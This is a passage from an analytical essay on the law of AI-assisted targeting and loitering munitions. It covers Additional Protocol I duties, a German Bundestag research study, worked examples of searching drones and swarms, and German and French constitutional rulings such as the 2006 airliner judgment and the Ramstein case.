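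### What suppliers owe

SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) reports that targeting software often needs monitoring and updates from its supplier while an army is using it, and that an army with too few technical staff may also rely on the supplier's advice. By contrast, the maker of an artillery shell has little to do with it after delivery.

This closer involvement has legal consequences. Employees who knowingly help to commit a war crime may be criminally liable. Employees are normally civilians, but an engineer who adjusts the software for a particular strike may be participating directly in hostilities and would then lose protection from attack. Military use can also make a data centre a military target. Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, although they also provided many civilian services. European governments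 that run military software on commercial servers should consider this risk to civilian services.

Under the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid contributing to abuses and take more care in war zones. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which other organisations also signed, applies these principles to targeting software. The signatories want companies to refuse contracts if they can't meaningfully prevent or reduce the risk of abuse. They accept that a company may have little influence over how its product is used once it has signed a contract.

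A company's own limits can have the same gap as the Geneva text. The American company Anthropic said that its AI was not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that it would not knowingly supply the technology for that use. Yet its Claude model reportedly helped US forces identify targets in Iran through Maven, where people approved the strikes. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) therefore treats the human in the loop as a possible source of false legitimacy.

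The Centre for Future Generations (2026) points out that the safeguards in the EU's AI Act do not cover military use of platforms such as Palantir's. For now, the most practical tool is the purchase contract. A defence ministry can require the supplier to disclose error rates, announce every retraining, preserve logs and give reviewers access, and can withhold payment if the supplier does not comply.

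### Staff work and protected sites

Commanders relied on other people's work long before they had software. An analyst finds a howitzer in a photograph, a colleague checks the map, and a general approves the strike without having seen either. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that humanitarian law permits people to use automated tools for these judgements, within limits. If a general may rely on an analyst, it seems odd to forbid relying on software that makes fewer mistakes.

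The comparison between targeting software and human analysts is fair for a single target. A general can ask an analyst how sure they are and why, but analysts can't always explain their judgements either. The comparison is less convincing for 2,000 targets a day. Human staff work slowly, which limits how many strikes an army can launch on poor evidence, and the software removes much of that limit.

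*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) notes that proponents also expect more accurate operations and better compliance with the law. Software could compare the howitzer's position with a map of hospitals and water plants, look for people in the video and estimate the damage from each type of shell. Article 36 replies that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have suffered, and that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. This is a good answer to claims about current practice, but it does not show that software would do harm if it only warned of civilians.

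The proposals differ on such warnings. Human Rights Watch's moratorium might allow them, because a warning is not the basis for an attack. The joint statement would halt the use of AI tools "in the conduct of military targeting", which would presumably include a program that spots a clinic beside the howitzer. It would be better to exempt software that can only stop or delay a strike. Even then, an officer who relies on the warnings may take the absence of one as proof that no civilians are there, when the clinic has opened too recently to be on the map.

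## Whether humanitarian law requires a human judgement for each attack

All four views depend on what the existing rules already require of a commander. No article of the main treaty, published by the ICRC as *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), requires a person to approve each strike. The governments that negotiated it between 1974 and 1977 assumed that people would choose the targets, so they had little reason to write such a rule. They did require attackers to evaluate what a target is, how much civilian harm to expect and when to stop. Lawyers disagree about whether a person must make these evaluations for every target or can make them once, before releasing a weapon that finds its own targets.

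### The wording of the Protocol

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so a frigate's guns carry out an attack when they fire at an aircraft that is bombing the ship. The definition sets no maximum size or duration. A single shell is an attack, but soldiers also use the word for a two-day assault by a brigade. The lack of a limit causes much of the dispute, because most of the other duties apply to "an attack".

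Article 57 places its pre-launch duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. It also provides that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once its unlawfulness becomes apparent, but does not specify who must notice the problem or act on it. The duty to cancel or suspend continues after launch, when a weapon that searches for targets on its own may be out of contact.

Under the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b), the lawfulness of an attack depends on the attacker's forecast, not the outcome. In the Galić case of 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position could have expected. The test assumes that a person used some information to make a forecast, but that person need not have been watching when the shell landed.

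Under Article 50, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that civilians normally use, such as houses and schools. Recognition software produces a score, so somebody has to decide which scores leave too much doubt, and the treaty sets no threshold. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule in Article 50 applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information.

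Article 41 protects anyone who has been captured, clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to fight, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It covers people who are recognised as being in this position and those who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as such, so an attacker is not exempt simply because they failed to look.

### Judging each strike or judging in advance

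On the strike-by-strike reading, only people can make these evaluations, and they must make them when a weapon is about to hit a particular target. The duties bind people, and words such as "doubt" and "excessive" call for judgements that nobody has reduced to a formula. At an online meeting of the expert group in May 2025, Human Rights Watch argued that control should be exercised "at the time of attack, not long before", because somebody has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in a situation that changes quickly (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). SWP (2021), a Berlin foreign policy institute, wrote that weapons lack appropriate human control if people decide neither the target nor how to engage it.

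Under the advance reading, a person may make the evaluations beforehand if they can foresee and limit the weapon's effects. This condition comes largely from Article 51(4), which treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Supporters can cite the accepted use of cruise missiles, which may fly for an hour or more towards a building that planners chose the day before. Armies do not assume that an officer must reassess the building in the final minute. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany told the May meeting that direct control is not always necessary.

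The comparison with the cruise missile is only partly convincing. The planners of a missile strike have looked at a particular building and the houses around it. Someone who releases a searching drone has approved a description of a target, such as "self-propelled howitzer", without knowing where the drone will find one or who will be near it.

The Protocol's wording fits better with the reading that a human can make the judgement in advance. Its test depends on what an attacker expects, and an attacker can form that expectation half an hour before a strike. Several supporters of human control concede this point. According to Varella, the United Kingdom accepted that humanitarian law contains no deliberate requirement of human control but called such control essential for complying with it. The ICRC wanted people to keep control over a weapon's effects but did not ask for direct physical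 control at all times.

But a single judgement at launch is not always enough. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, and the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies until the strike. A commander's forecast also depends on facts that may change while the weapon is in the air, such as the absence of farmers. The advance reading is plausible only if the commander has good reason to think those facts will hold until the strike, or if somebody can stop the weapon when they change.

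### What the Bundestag's researchers concluded

The German Bundestag's research service examined this question in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme*, a study dated 6 November 2026. Nicole Gohlke, a Left Party member, commissioned it. The study does not represent the Bundestag's opinion and is not binding.

The Bundestag study's conclusion favours the view that human judgement can be exercised in advance. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, quotes the study as finding that the law does not prescribe which decisions a human must take part in, or to what extent. The necessary degree of human intervention depends mainly on the state of the technology and on what the particular weapon can do. The result of an attack must comply with humanitarian law whether a human or a machine decides on it.

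Monroy (2026), in *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law*, cites a stricter passage in which the researchers call target identification and target selection critical functions that armies cannot currently use lawfully without human intervention. Deciding how a person or an object becomes a legitimate target takes "a contextual understanding" that they think algorithms cannot provide.

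These two findings are compatible if the stricter one describes today's software and the more permissive one describes the law. The need for a person in target selection would then shrink as the software improved, but in practice the defence ministry's own weapon reviewers would decide when it was good enough. The stricter passage is also too broad if it covers every kind of target, because recognising a missile over the open sea takes far less contextual understanding than recognising a fighter in a town.

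The researchers accept that difference and write that less human interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city. Human Rights Watch had objected to similar reasoning in May 2025. It argued that a weapon built for empty areas is likely to spread or be misused, and that the level of human control should determine where an army may use a weapon, not the reverse. That argument is a good reason to want a treaty, but it does not make a particular strike at sea unlawful.

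The study lists five criteria for meaningful or effective human control, which it presents as proposals for putting the concept into practice:

- information about the system and an understanding of it
- predictability
- supervision and the possibility of intervening
- effective means of intervention
- attribution of responsibility

For a drone that searches for howitzers, understanding would mean that the commander knows which vehicles the software confuses with howitzers and in what weather. Predictability would mean that the commander can say roughly what the drone will do over the area it is sent to search, including when its camera fails. Supervision would require someone to follow the flight. Even with an abort button, that person could not intervene effectively if the picture reached the screen two seconds before impact. Human Rights Watch likewise said in May 2025 that the value of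 "kill switches" depends on how much time the operator has. Attribution would require a record of who released the drone and on what information.

The Protocol supports some of these criteria more strongly than others. Without understanding the weapon and being able to predict its behaviour, a commander can hardly verify targets or forecast civilian harm, and so will usually breach the Protocol. Supervision and the ability to intervene help to fulfil the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, but an artillery crew has neither once it has fired a shell. A commander may therefore act lawfully without fully meeting the supervision criterion if the weapon's flight is short and the area is empty.

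### Thirty minutes over 100 square kilometres

Suppose a commander releases a loitering munition, an attack drone that circles until it finds a target, over a 10 km by 10 km area. It may search for 30 minutes and strike one self-propelled howitzer. Civilians left the area weeks ago, and a reconnaissance flight that morning found four howitzers and two tractors. No operator checks the selected target before the munition dives.

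At 120 km/h the munition flies 60 km in half an hour. If its camera covers a strip 500 metres wide, it will inspect at most 30 square kilometres, less than a third of the area. The commander does not know which part it will inspect, so the assessment has to hold for the whole area.

A working howitzer is a military target, so the hard part of verification is recognising one. Suppose tests show that the software recognises 90% of howitzers and mistakes 1% of tractors for them. If it processed each of the four howitzers and two tractors once, it would on average mark 3.6 howitzers and 0.02 tractors, so about one mark in 180 would be wrong. The software can also mistake other military vehicles for howitzers. The chassis of the Soviet-designed 2S1 howitzer derives from the MT-LB, a tracked carrier that armies also use as an ambulance. Article 21 protects medical vehicles, so the tests must include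 ambulances as well as tractors.

Under the strike-by-strike reading, the commander breaches Article 57 despite these good figures, because nobody has verified the vehicle that the munition will hit. Under the advance reading, the morning flight and test results may be enough to comply.

But that answer changes if an operator could easily have looked at the target. Article 57 requires "everything feasible" to verify a target, which Germany and the United Kingdom interpret as everything practically possible, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. If the radio link works and the operator has ten seconds to look at the picture, the advance reading probably also requires the operator to look. A commander could object that the transmission would reveal the operator's position or that one operator is handling 30 munitions. The first objection may be sound, but the second is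 weak if the army could have trained more operators.

Proportionality is easy to assess here. The commander expects almost no civilians anywhere in the area, so there is almost no civilian harm to weigh against the value of destroying a howitzer. The argument for advance judgement is strongest in such a case, because the assessment is the same wherever the munition finds its target.

Surrender is harder to judge in advance. A crew might drive its howitzer towards the attacker's lines with the barrel turned backwards and a white cloth on the turret. An operator would probably recognise this as surrender, but software that has learned only the shape of the vehicle would attack it. Supporters of advance judgement can reply that a surrender within half an hour is unlikely, and that a distant artillery crew would not see the cloth either. However, Article 41 also protects people whose surrender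 the attacker should have recognised. If the munition sends video to an operator who could have seen the cloth, the comparison with artillery no longer holds.

Finally, the attack must stop if it becomes apparent that it is unlawful. If a reconnaissance crew sees a bus enter the area after ten minutes, somebody must be able to warn the commander and recall the munition, or at least keep it away from the road. If nobody can do this, the commander should have included the risk of a bus arriving in the original forecast.

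### Twelve hours, a village or armed people

The table changes one factor at a time and assumes, as before, that nobody checks the target before the dive.

| Case | Strike-by-strike reading | Advance reading |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, no civilians expected | Breach of Article 57 | No breach if tests and reconnaissance support the forecast and no further check is feasible |
| 12 hours | Breach of Article 57 | Breach of Article 57 unless somebody renews the assessment or the area is reliably closed |
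| A village in the area | Breach of Article 57, and of Article 51 if excessive harm is foreseeable | Breach of both articles unless the munition stays away from the village |
| Armed persons as the target class | Breach of Articles 50 and 57, and of Article 41 if it attacks someone surrendering | Breach of the same articles in almost every realistic setting |

Few small munitions can fly for 12 hours, but an army could keep sending replacements under the same order. Over 12 hours, they could inspect the equivalent of the whole area about seven times. Meanwhile, howitzer crews move after firing, and farmers may return. Suppose three of the four howitzers leave and 40 tractors arrive for the harvest. One look at each vehicle would then produce an average of 0.9 correct marks and 0.4 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the marks would be wrong. If the last howitzer also left, every mark would be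 wrong, even though the software's accuracy had not changed since the morning.

A commander could solve much of this problem by sending a reconnaissance flight every 30 minutes and renewing the order each time, for a total of 24 assessments in 12 hours. At sea, or in a fenced area with guarded roads, a single assessment might remain valid for much longer. No fixed number of minutes therefore separates lawful from unlawful use.

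If there is a village in the search area, the result of the proportionality test depends on where the munition finds a howitzer. A strike two kilometres from the nearest house may endanger nobody, but the same strike in the schoolyard could kill 30 children. The commander can't make one judgement before launch that covers both places. The simplest remedy is to program the munition to stay away from the village. If the village is one kilometre across, excluding it with a 500-metre buffer on every side would remove about three square kilometres, or 3% of the search area. A commander who could exclude the village with so little loss of search area and did not would have failed to take a feasible precaution, even if the munition struck elsewhere.

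The two readings converge when the target class is armed persons instead of howitzers. Carrying a weapon does not make someone a lawful target. Hunters, police officers and civilian guards carry guns, and Article 28 allows medical personnel on medical aircraft to carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. The munition would also need to recognise a fighter who is wounded or about to surrender. An advance assessment could cover these risks only if the commander had strong reasons to believe that every armed person in the area was an enemy still able to fight, perhaps in a trench under continuous observation. Even then, the first explosion might wound some soldiers and lead others to surrender.

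### Lost links

In the November trials in Lithuania, the Bundeswehr tested about 100 loitering munitions from Helsing and Stark, according to Monroy. The munitions carried plaster instead of explosives and dived onto tanks after reconnaissance drones had supplied the target data. According to Wiegold, a person for now supervises how the German munitions find and allocate targets, but the software carries out much of the process and the operator only confirms its steps. Helsing's HX-2 can reportedly still recognise and engage a target after losing its connection.

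The legal effect of a lost link depends on when the link fails. If it fails after the operator has marked a howitzer one kilometre from the munition, a munition flying at 180 km/h will hit the howitzer 20 seconds later. A person has verified the target, and the operator has lost only the chance to call off the dive in those 20 seconds. Artillery crews firing at long range cannot stop a shell in flight either, and its flight lasts longer than 20 seconds.

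If the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, the munition has to crash, return or select a target itself. The Bundestag's researchers report conditions that others have proposed for this situation. The munition would have to pursue one specific target that people had identified beforehand, not anything that matches a general profile. It could operate without contact only in an extremely small area and for an extremely short time. If it left the area or the time ran out, it would have to deactivate itself or return. Its behaviour would also have to remain predictable if a sensor failed or something unexpected happened.

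The condition on identified targets would rule out the search for howitzers in the example, because the commander has specified only a type of vehicle. It would still allow a limited pursuit. Suppose the link fails when the munition is five kilometres from a howitzer that the operator has marked. During the 100-second flight, the howitzer could move about 830 metres at 30 km/h, so the munition would need to search a circle of roughly two square kilometres, a fiftieth of the original area. It could still find a different howitzer there, so the software should compare any howitzer it detects with the last image of the marked one.

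The study also sets out a more permissive test, under which a weapon could conceivably be used without continuous supervision if its options are limited in time and space, people can predict with sufficient certainty what will happen in the area, and they can establish beforehand that the attack will probably comply with the law. The half-hour search for howitzers might pass this test, although it fails the stricter test's condition on identified targets. The two tests correspond roughly to the two readings. The researchers present the strict conditions as demands from the debate, not as rules of existing law.

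Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich, who once took part in the Geneva talks as an expert, told Wiegold that the study shows loitering munitions pose no control problem if soldiers use them correctly. This is convincing for a munition that finishes an attack on a marked howitzer, but much less so for Monroy's example of one that circles for hours and then dives onto a tank because the tank's shape, heat or sound matches a database. Gohlke goes too far in the other direction in claiming that anyone who buys drones able to attack without a radio link "knowingly accepts breaches of international law". Whether a breach is likely depends on what the drone may attack after the link fails, and an army can restrict that through software and orders.

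### Swarms

The study treats swarms as a second special case. A swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and divide tasks among themselves. If the commander in the example released 20 munitions as a swarm, the forecast would have to cover their combined behaviour.

Supervision becomes harder because the number of decisions grows faster than the number of people. If the swarm finds ten vehicles within a minute, one operator has six seconds for each. Small risks also accumulate. If each of 20 strikes has a 1% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, the chance that at least one will do so is 18%, provided the mistakes are independent. They probably would not be, because all 20 munitions run the same software and might all recognise a type of tractor correctly, or all attack it.

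If the law requires a human judgement for each strike, a person would have to verify all 20 of the swarm's targets. If a judgement made in advance is enough, the commander may assess the swarm's mission once, but must add up the expected harm from all the strikes and know how the munitions share information. A cap on strikes and a pause after the first few would help, because someone could check the results before allowing the rest.

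### How wide one attack may be

The swarm also shows why the missing limit in Article 49 matters, because its 20 strikes might be one attack or 20. A rule that a human must judge every attack would require 20 decisions if each strike is a separate attack, but a single decision could cover all the strikes if they are one attack.

Germany and the United Kingdom, among others, declared on ratifying the Protocol that they assess the military advantage from an attack "considered as a whole" and not from isolated parts of it. This makes sense if one strike serves mainly as a diversion for another. The statute of the International Criminal Court also refers to the "overall" military advantage in its definition of the war crime of disproportionate attack. But neither the declarations nor the statute's definition deals with verification. A commander who counts the combined advantage of destroying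 four howitzers must still verify each target separately.

Some provisions of the Protocol support a narrower view. Article 57 distinguishes "military operations", which require constant care, from an "attack", which somebody plans, launches and may have to suspend, so an attack is presumably smaller than a whole campaign. Article 51(5)(a) also forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separate targets in a town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single target. If two howitzers stand at opposite ends of a village, the attacker may not shell everything between them as if it were one position. The rule does not apply to an empty forest, which suggests that broader attacks may be lawful where there are few civilians.

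Few governments would accept the consequences of defining an attack very broadly or very narrowly. If an attack could last a week and cover 100 square kilometres, one signature could authorise every strike that week, and the duties that apply before launch would not protect anyone who arrived later. If every explosion were a separate attack that needed its own human decision, armed forces would have to give up the SMArt 155 shell and automatic ships' guns.

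A more workable interpretation would treat strikes as one attack only if the commander can assess them together on the same current information. The half-hour search for a howitzer could then be one attack. Twelve hours of replacements would be several attacks, unless conditions in the area were unusually stable, and strikes inside a village would need separate assessments. This interpretation fits the purpose of Article 57, but it is not settled law, and no international court appears to have ruled on the question for autonomous weapons.

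German policy leaves the question open too. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the government considers it possible in principle to use weapons without human involvement. Two months later, the government told parliament that armed unmanned systems are subject to the same legal requirements as other weapons (Bundestag, *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme*, 2026). That is correct, but those requirements do not specify how long a commander's assessment remains valid. In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, the constitutional lawyer Marxsen (2026) finds that "relevant human control" still needs to be defined more precisely and urges Germany to push for international rules. Until states agree on such rules, each army has to write the limits on time, area and number of strikes into its own orders.

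## What national constitutions forbid

A constitution binds both the army and the defence ministry, which can change their own orders and directives. Part of Germany's constitution cannot be changed by any parliamentary majority, which is one reason the constitutional argument about autonomous weapons is most developed there. No constitutional court in Europe has ruled on autonomous weapons or targeting software, so the argument relies on cases about other subjects, above all one about a hijacked airliner.

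### The hijacked airliner

In January 2003 an armed man seized a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to fly into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he eventually landed. The Bundestag passed the Aviation Security Act of January 2005 with this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if somebody was going to use it to kill people and nothing else could prevent this. Six people brought a constitutional complaint, arguing that the Act allowed the state to kill the victims of a crime.

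The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the provision void. One reason was that the armed forces could not use military weapons in disaster relief, a point the court partly reversed in 2012. The more lasting reason came from the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Article 1(1) makes human dignity inviolable, and Article 2(2) protects the right to life. Parliament may limit that right by statute, but not in a way that violates dignity.

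The court judges whether the state has violated a person's dignity by asking whether it treats that person as a "mere object". The passengers on a hijacked plane cannot escape or influence what happens to them. If the air force shoots them down, the state kills them to save others and decides by itself that their lives count for less. The judges concluded that this denies the passengers the value every human being has.

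They also rejected the arguments in the Act's defence. They called the idea that passengers consent to this risk when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". They held that the passengers' dignity did not depend on how long they had left to live, even if that was only minutes. The state also has a duty to protect people on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

The court also considered the quality of the information behind a decision to shoot. A pilots' association told it that fighter pilots flying alongside a hijacked plane learn little about the situation on board. A cabin crew union added that this situation could change within seconds, while a minister had to decide under extreme time pressure. The judges found it inconceivable that a statute could authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people, especially on such uncertain facts.

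The court judged the hijackers differently. A hijacker who plans to kill people is responsible for the danger and can end it at any time by turning away or landing. Holding hijackers to the consequences of their own choices treats them as responsible people, not as objects. If the air force is unsure of their intentions, the hijackers bear the risk of a mistake, because they caused the doubt and could remove it. The court therefore found that shooting down a plane with only attackers on board, or an unmanned aircraft, would not violate human dignity.

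The court limited its conclusion to deployments "outside of a state of war". It also declined to decide whether people might have to sacrifice their lives if an attack aimed to destroy the state itself, because the Act dealt with ordinary criminals and mentally unstable people as well as terrorists.

### Combatants, mistakes and bystanders

If a German drone searched a trench and its software selected an enemy soldier, the 2006 judgment would give little direct support for calling this a violation of dignity. Under the Aviation Security Act, a cabinet minister would have taken the decision personally, and the court still found a violation. It objected to what the state would do to the passengers, regardless of who decided. To accept Heyns's moral argument that only a person may decide to kill, the court would have to extend dignity to how the state reaches its decision.

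The soldier also resembles the hijacker more than the passengers, though not completely. A hijacker has chosen to attack, whereas a conscript asleep in a dugout is a lawful target because of his status and may have had no choice about being there. The Act also required the air force to try warning and diverting the plane before shooting it down, which gave the people on board a chance to show they were harmless. A drone that can't recognise surrender gives the soldier no such chance. The lack of that chance is probably the best argument from the 2006 judgment against letting software select soldiers, but it would also count against much long-range artillery.

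A 1969 ruling on a household survey, from which the 2006 judges took part of their test, fits some targeting software better. The court allowed questions about people's holidays but warned that the state may not catalogue a person's whole personality as if the person were a thing. Software that scores people by their contacts and movements and proposes the highest scorers as targets comes close to such cataloguing. A German version of Lavender would therefore be more open to challenge than a German version of Avengers, even if an officer approved every name.

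The court made hijackers bear the risk of uncertainty because they had created it. This reason does not apply to a civilian whom the software mistakes for a combatant, such as a farmer on a tractor, because he has created no danger. But the Act authorised the killing of people whom the minister knew to be innocent, whereas a drone that attacks the tractor kills by mistake. A German court would be more likely to ask whether the armed forces had a legal basis for the attack and took enough care to protect life.

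The ministry can less easily call the deaths mistakes if it knows the error rate in advance. If one mark in 180 is wrong and the army strikes 1,800 marked objects, the ministry can expect about ten wrong strikes, although it can't say whom they will hit. States accept predictable deaths when they license cars or train pilots, so the number alone does not show a violation of dignity. The argument that dignity was violated would be much stronger if a commander lowered the software's threshold because deaths among the local population seemed unimportant.

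Civilians whom the attacker expects to kill incidentally most closely resemble the airline passengers. A family living beside a howitzer is innocent, may have nowhere to go and will probably die in the strike. The strike would work just as well if the family were away, and shooting down the airliner would have worked just as well without passengers. Any argument that the strike therefore does not use the family as a means applies equally to the passengers.

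If the court's reasoning applied fully in war, it would forbid every attack in which a commander expects civilians to die, including attacks that humanitarian law permits. Germany could then hardly defend itself, although the Basic Law provides for armed forces to do so. The exception for war avoids this result, but the court did not explain what dignity still requires during a war.

Even in peacetime, the judges treated people under the falling debris differently from the passengers. The minister had to take the lives of those on the ground into account, but the risk to them did not make the provision unconstitutional. If a court applied the same approach to the family beside the howitzer, the outcome might depend on whether anybody had considered them. An automated strike would be harder to defend if nobody had done so than if a commander had weighed the risk beforehand.

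### What no majority can change

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, often called the eternity clause, forbids constitutional amendments that affect the principles in Articles 1 and 20. These include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The clause does not list the right to life in Article 2, although the Federal Constitutional Court regards life as the basis of dignity.

If letting software select people as targets violates human dignity, Germany could not authorise it even with a two-thirds majority in both chambers, nor accept it through a NATO standard. If it only limits the right to life, an ordinary statute might be enough. No German court has decided which view is correct.

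Bringing a case that would decide the matter is also difficult. In 2006 the complainants could challenge a statute and show that they often travelled by plane. Germany has no comparable statute authorising autonomous weapons, and the rules are instead in ministry policies, contracts and orders, which are much harder to challenge. The people most at risk would be enemy soldiers and civilians abroad. The government rejects weapons beyond human control, but a later government could change this policy.

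In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to continue working on a Bundeswehr software project because he thought it might support the war in Iraq. Germany's Federal Administrative Court cleared him of disobedience in 2005, relying on the freedom of conscience in Article 4 of the Basic Law. German law also allows soldiers to disobey orders that violate human dignity. An officer might use these rules to refuse to launch a drone that selects people as targets. That would protect the officer's conscience, but the army could give the task to someone else.

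### The Ramstein judgment

Another case concerned what the German state must prevent an ally from doing, rather than what it may do itself, as in the airliner case. Two Yemenis sued Germany in 2014 over an American drone strike that had killed their uncle, a Muslim cleric, in August 2012, and the case lasted almost eleven years. According to Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), a commentary for law students, the strike also killed a policeman and three suspected members of al-Qaeda.

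American crews control such drones from the United States. Because of the Earth's curvature, a single satellite can't carry the signal from there to the Middle East, so the signal passes through the US air base at Ramstein in south-western Germany. The United States told the German defence ministry in 2010 and 2011 that it planned a relay station there for this purpose, and the ministry raised no objections.

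An administrative court in Cologne dismissed the claim, but in 2019 a higher court in Münster ordered the German government to make sure that American use of the base complied with international law. The Federal Administrative Court reversed that order in 2020. On 15 July 2025 the Constitutional Court dismissed the complaint but recognised that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad, even when the danger comes from another state.

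The court started from a general mandate to uphold basic human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law. Individuals can rely on this mandate in court only once it becomes a specific duty to protect them. This requires both a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law, in the English wording of The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025).

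Judges assess the connection from all the circumstances of the case. Germany must have made a specific contribution of some weight, but tolerating an ally's actions can qualify, and the decision to strike need not be made in Germany. The relay station seemed to meet this condition, since the United States had built it specifically for drone operations and the German government knew about it. The court worded this finding cautiously, and the finding did not determine the outcome of the case.

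A finding of serious danger requires weighty evidence that systematic violations are to be feared, not merely possible. The violations need not have happened yet. *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (Frau and Brunner, 2026) notes that the evidence may come from international courts or reports by human rights organisations. Past violations can point to future ones but do not prove the danger by themselves.

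The claim failed because the court did not find such a danger. The United States treats anyone who belongs to an armed group, formally or through their role, as a lawful target. The ICRC's narrower approach generally requires direct participation in hostilities. The court held that the American view was legally defensible and that the German government could therefore reasonably accept it. The judges did not have to decide whether an American assurance and diplomatic talks would have fulfilled a duty to protect.

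Courts must give the government's legal view decisive weight as long as it is defensible, which makes such claims very hard to win. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) criticises the court for missing a chance to give the duty "teeth" through judicial review. Courts have a reason for restraint, since the Basic Law places foreign policy mainly in the government's hands and lets Germany join alliances. But a government can defend more readings of the law when it is less settled, and the law on automated targeting is particularly unsettled.

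### Automated strikes supported from Germany

An ally might run recognition software on servers at a base in Germany and send the targets it finds to drones abroad. If the ally had built the servers for this purpose and the German government knew, the connection to Germany would be at least as strong as in the Ramstein case. The relay station at Ramstein only carries signals, while the servers would help determine what the drones attack. Data that only passed through a commercial network in Frankfurt would probably not create a sufficient connection.

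Proving a danger of systematic violations would be harder. A few wrong strikes would not suffice, and an error is not automatically a breach of humanitarian law. But software tends to repeat its mistakes. If tests showed that a system often mistook ambulances for armoured carriers, and the ally kept using it without further checks, a claimant could argue that violations resulted from how the system worked. Records showing that officers approved hundreds of targets an hour without looking at them would also support the claim.

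Claimants would rarely have access to such evidence, because the error rates and approval logs would belong to the ally or its supplier. They would depend on leaks, UN investigations or other courts. The ally could also argue that a commander may make the necessary judgement in advance. Since lawyers disagree about this, the German government could probably defend accepting that argument. The claim would be stronger if the ally's rules were indefensible on any reading of the law, for example if they treated every man of military age in an area as a target.

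In February 2026 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2026) added another obstacle when it refused to hear a complaint about arms exports to Israel. The claimant lived in Gaza and had lost his wife and daughter in one Israeli air strike, and his father and three brothers in another. He challenged two export licences worth about €4.5 million, mainly for tank transmission housings.

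According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Nothing to See Here*, the court left open whether Germany owed the man a duty of protection. Even if Germany did, the government would have wide discretion over how to protect him, and he had not shown that revoking these licences was the only way. In the server example, a claimant might prove both a connection and a danger and still not get the server shut down, because the government could seek assurances or demand an inspection instead.

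The conditions for a duty to protect do not apply in the same way to the Bundeswehr's own strikes. In 2020, in a case about foreign surveillance, the court held that basic rights bind German authorities abroad when they themselves interfere with those rights. Frau and Brunner point out that the court allowed the level of protection to differ abroad. How far this affects a German battlefield strike remains open, but a claimant would not first have to prove that Germany had systematically broken the law.

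### The Bundestag's vote

The need for parliamentary approval is another constitutional limit on the use of force. In 1994 the Constitutional Court inferred from the Basic Law that the Bundestag must approve armed deployments, in principle before they begin. The government may act first in an emergency but must then ask for approval. In the Deutscher Bundestag document of spring 2026 on AI and loitering munitions, members asked how parliament would decide in detail on the rules for using AI systems abroad. The government answered that every armed deployment needs a specific mandate and that parliament sets the framework for it.

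A mandate gives the Bundestag only limited control over software. Under a 2005 statute, the government's request for a mandate must describe the mission, the area, the legal basis, the forces' capabilities, the duration, the cost and the maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but can't amend it. Members who wanted to limit how long a drone may search for targets would have to persuade the government to include the limit before the vote.

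Automation also makes the cap on soldiers a weaker limit on force. A mandate for 500 soldiers limits force fairly well if each crew operates one gun, but much less if one operator can supervise 30 drones. A cap on the number of armed drones, or a description of the permitted level of autonomy, would restore some of the Bundestag's control. The government could include either in its requests without changing the constitution.

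The Bundestag may also have to approve the involvement of people who only work with the software. In 2008 the court ruled that the government should have asked the Bundestag before German crews joined NATO radar flights over Turkey in 2003, during the Iraq war. Soldiers can take part in an armed operation without carrying weapons if, for example, they supply information that matters for the use of force. By this reasoning, German officers who used Maven to prepare targets for a NATO combat operation would probably need a mandate. But the statute defines deployments by the involvement of soldiers, so it is less clear whether the Bundestag would have a vote if civilian contractors in Germany maintained the same system for an ally.

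### France and the chain of command

The French constitutional argument depends more on who controls armed force than on the dignity of those it kills. Under the 1958 constitution, the president is head of the armed forces, the government has the armed forces at its disposal, and the prime minister is responsible for national defence. In a 2014 case about whether serving soldiers could hold local elected office, the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, derived from these rules the principle that the state must have armed force freely at its disposal.

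The Defence Ethics Committee used this principle in 2021 when it advised France to renounce fully autonomous weapons. A weapon that rewrites its own rules breaks the chain of command between the elected authorities and the use of force. The government would have to answer for an attack without having decided how France used force.

This argument covers some cases that the argument from dignity does not. It applies equally to a drone that attacks an empty tank and one that attacks a soldier, and it does not depend on whether a machine can respect a human life. It also applies in wartime, when political control of the armed forces matters most.

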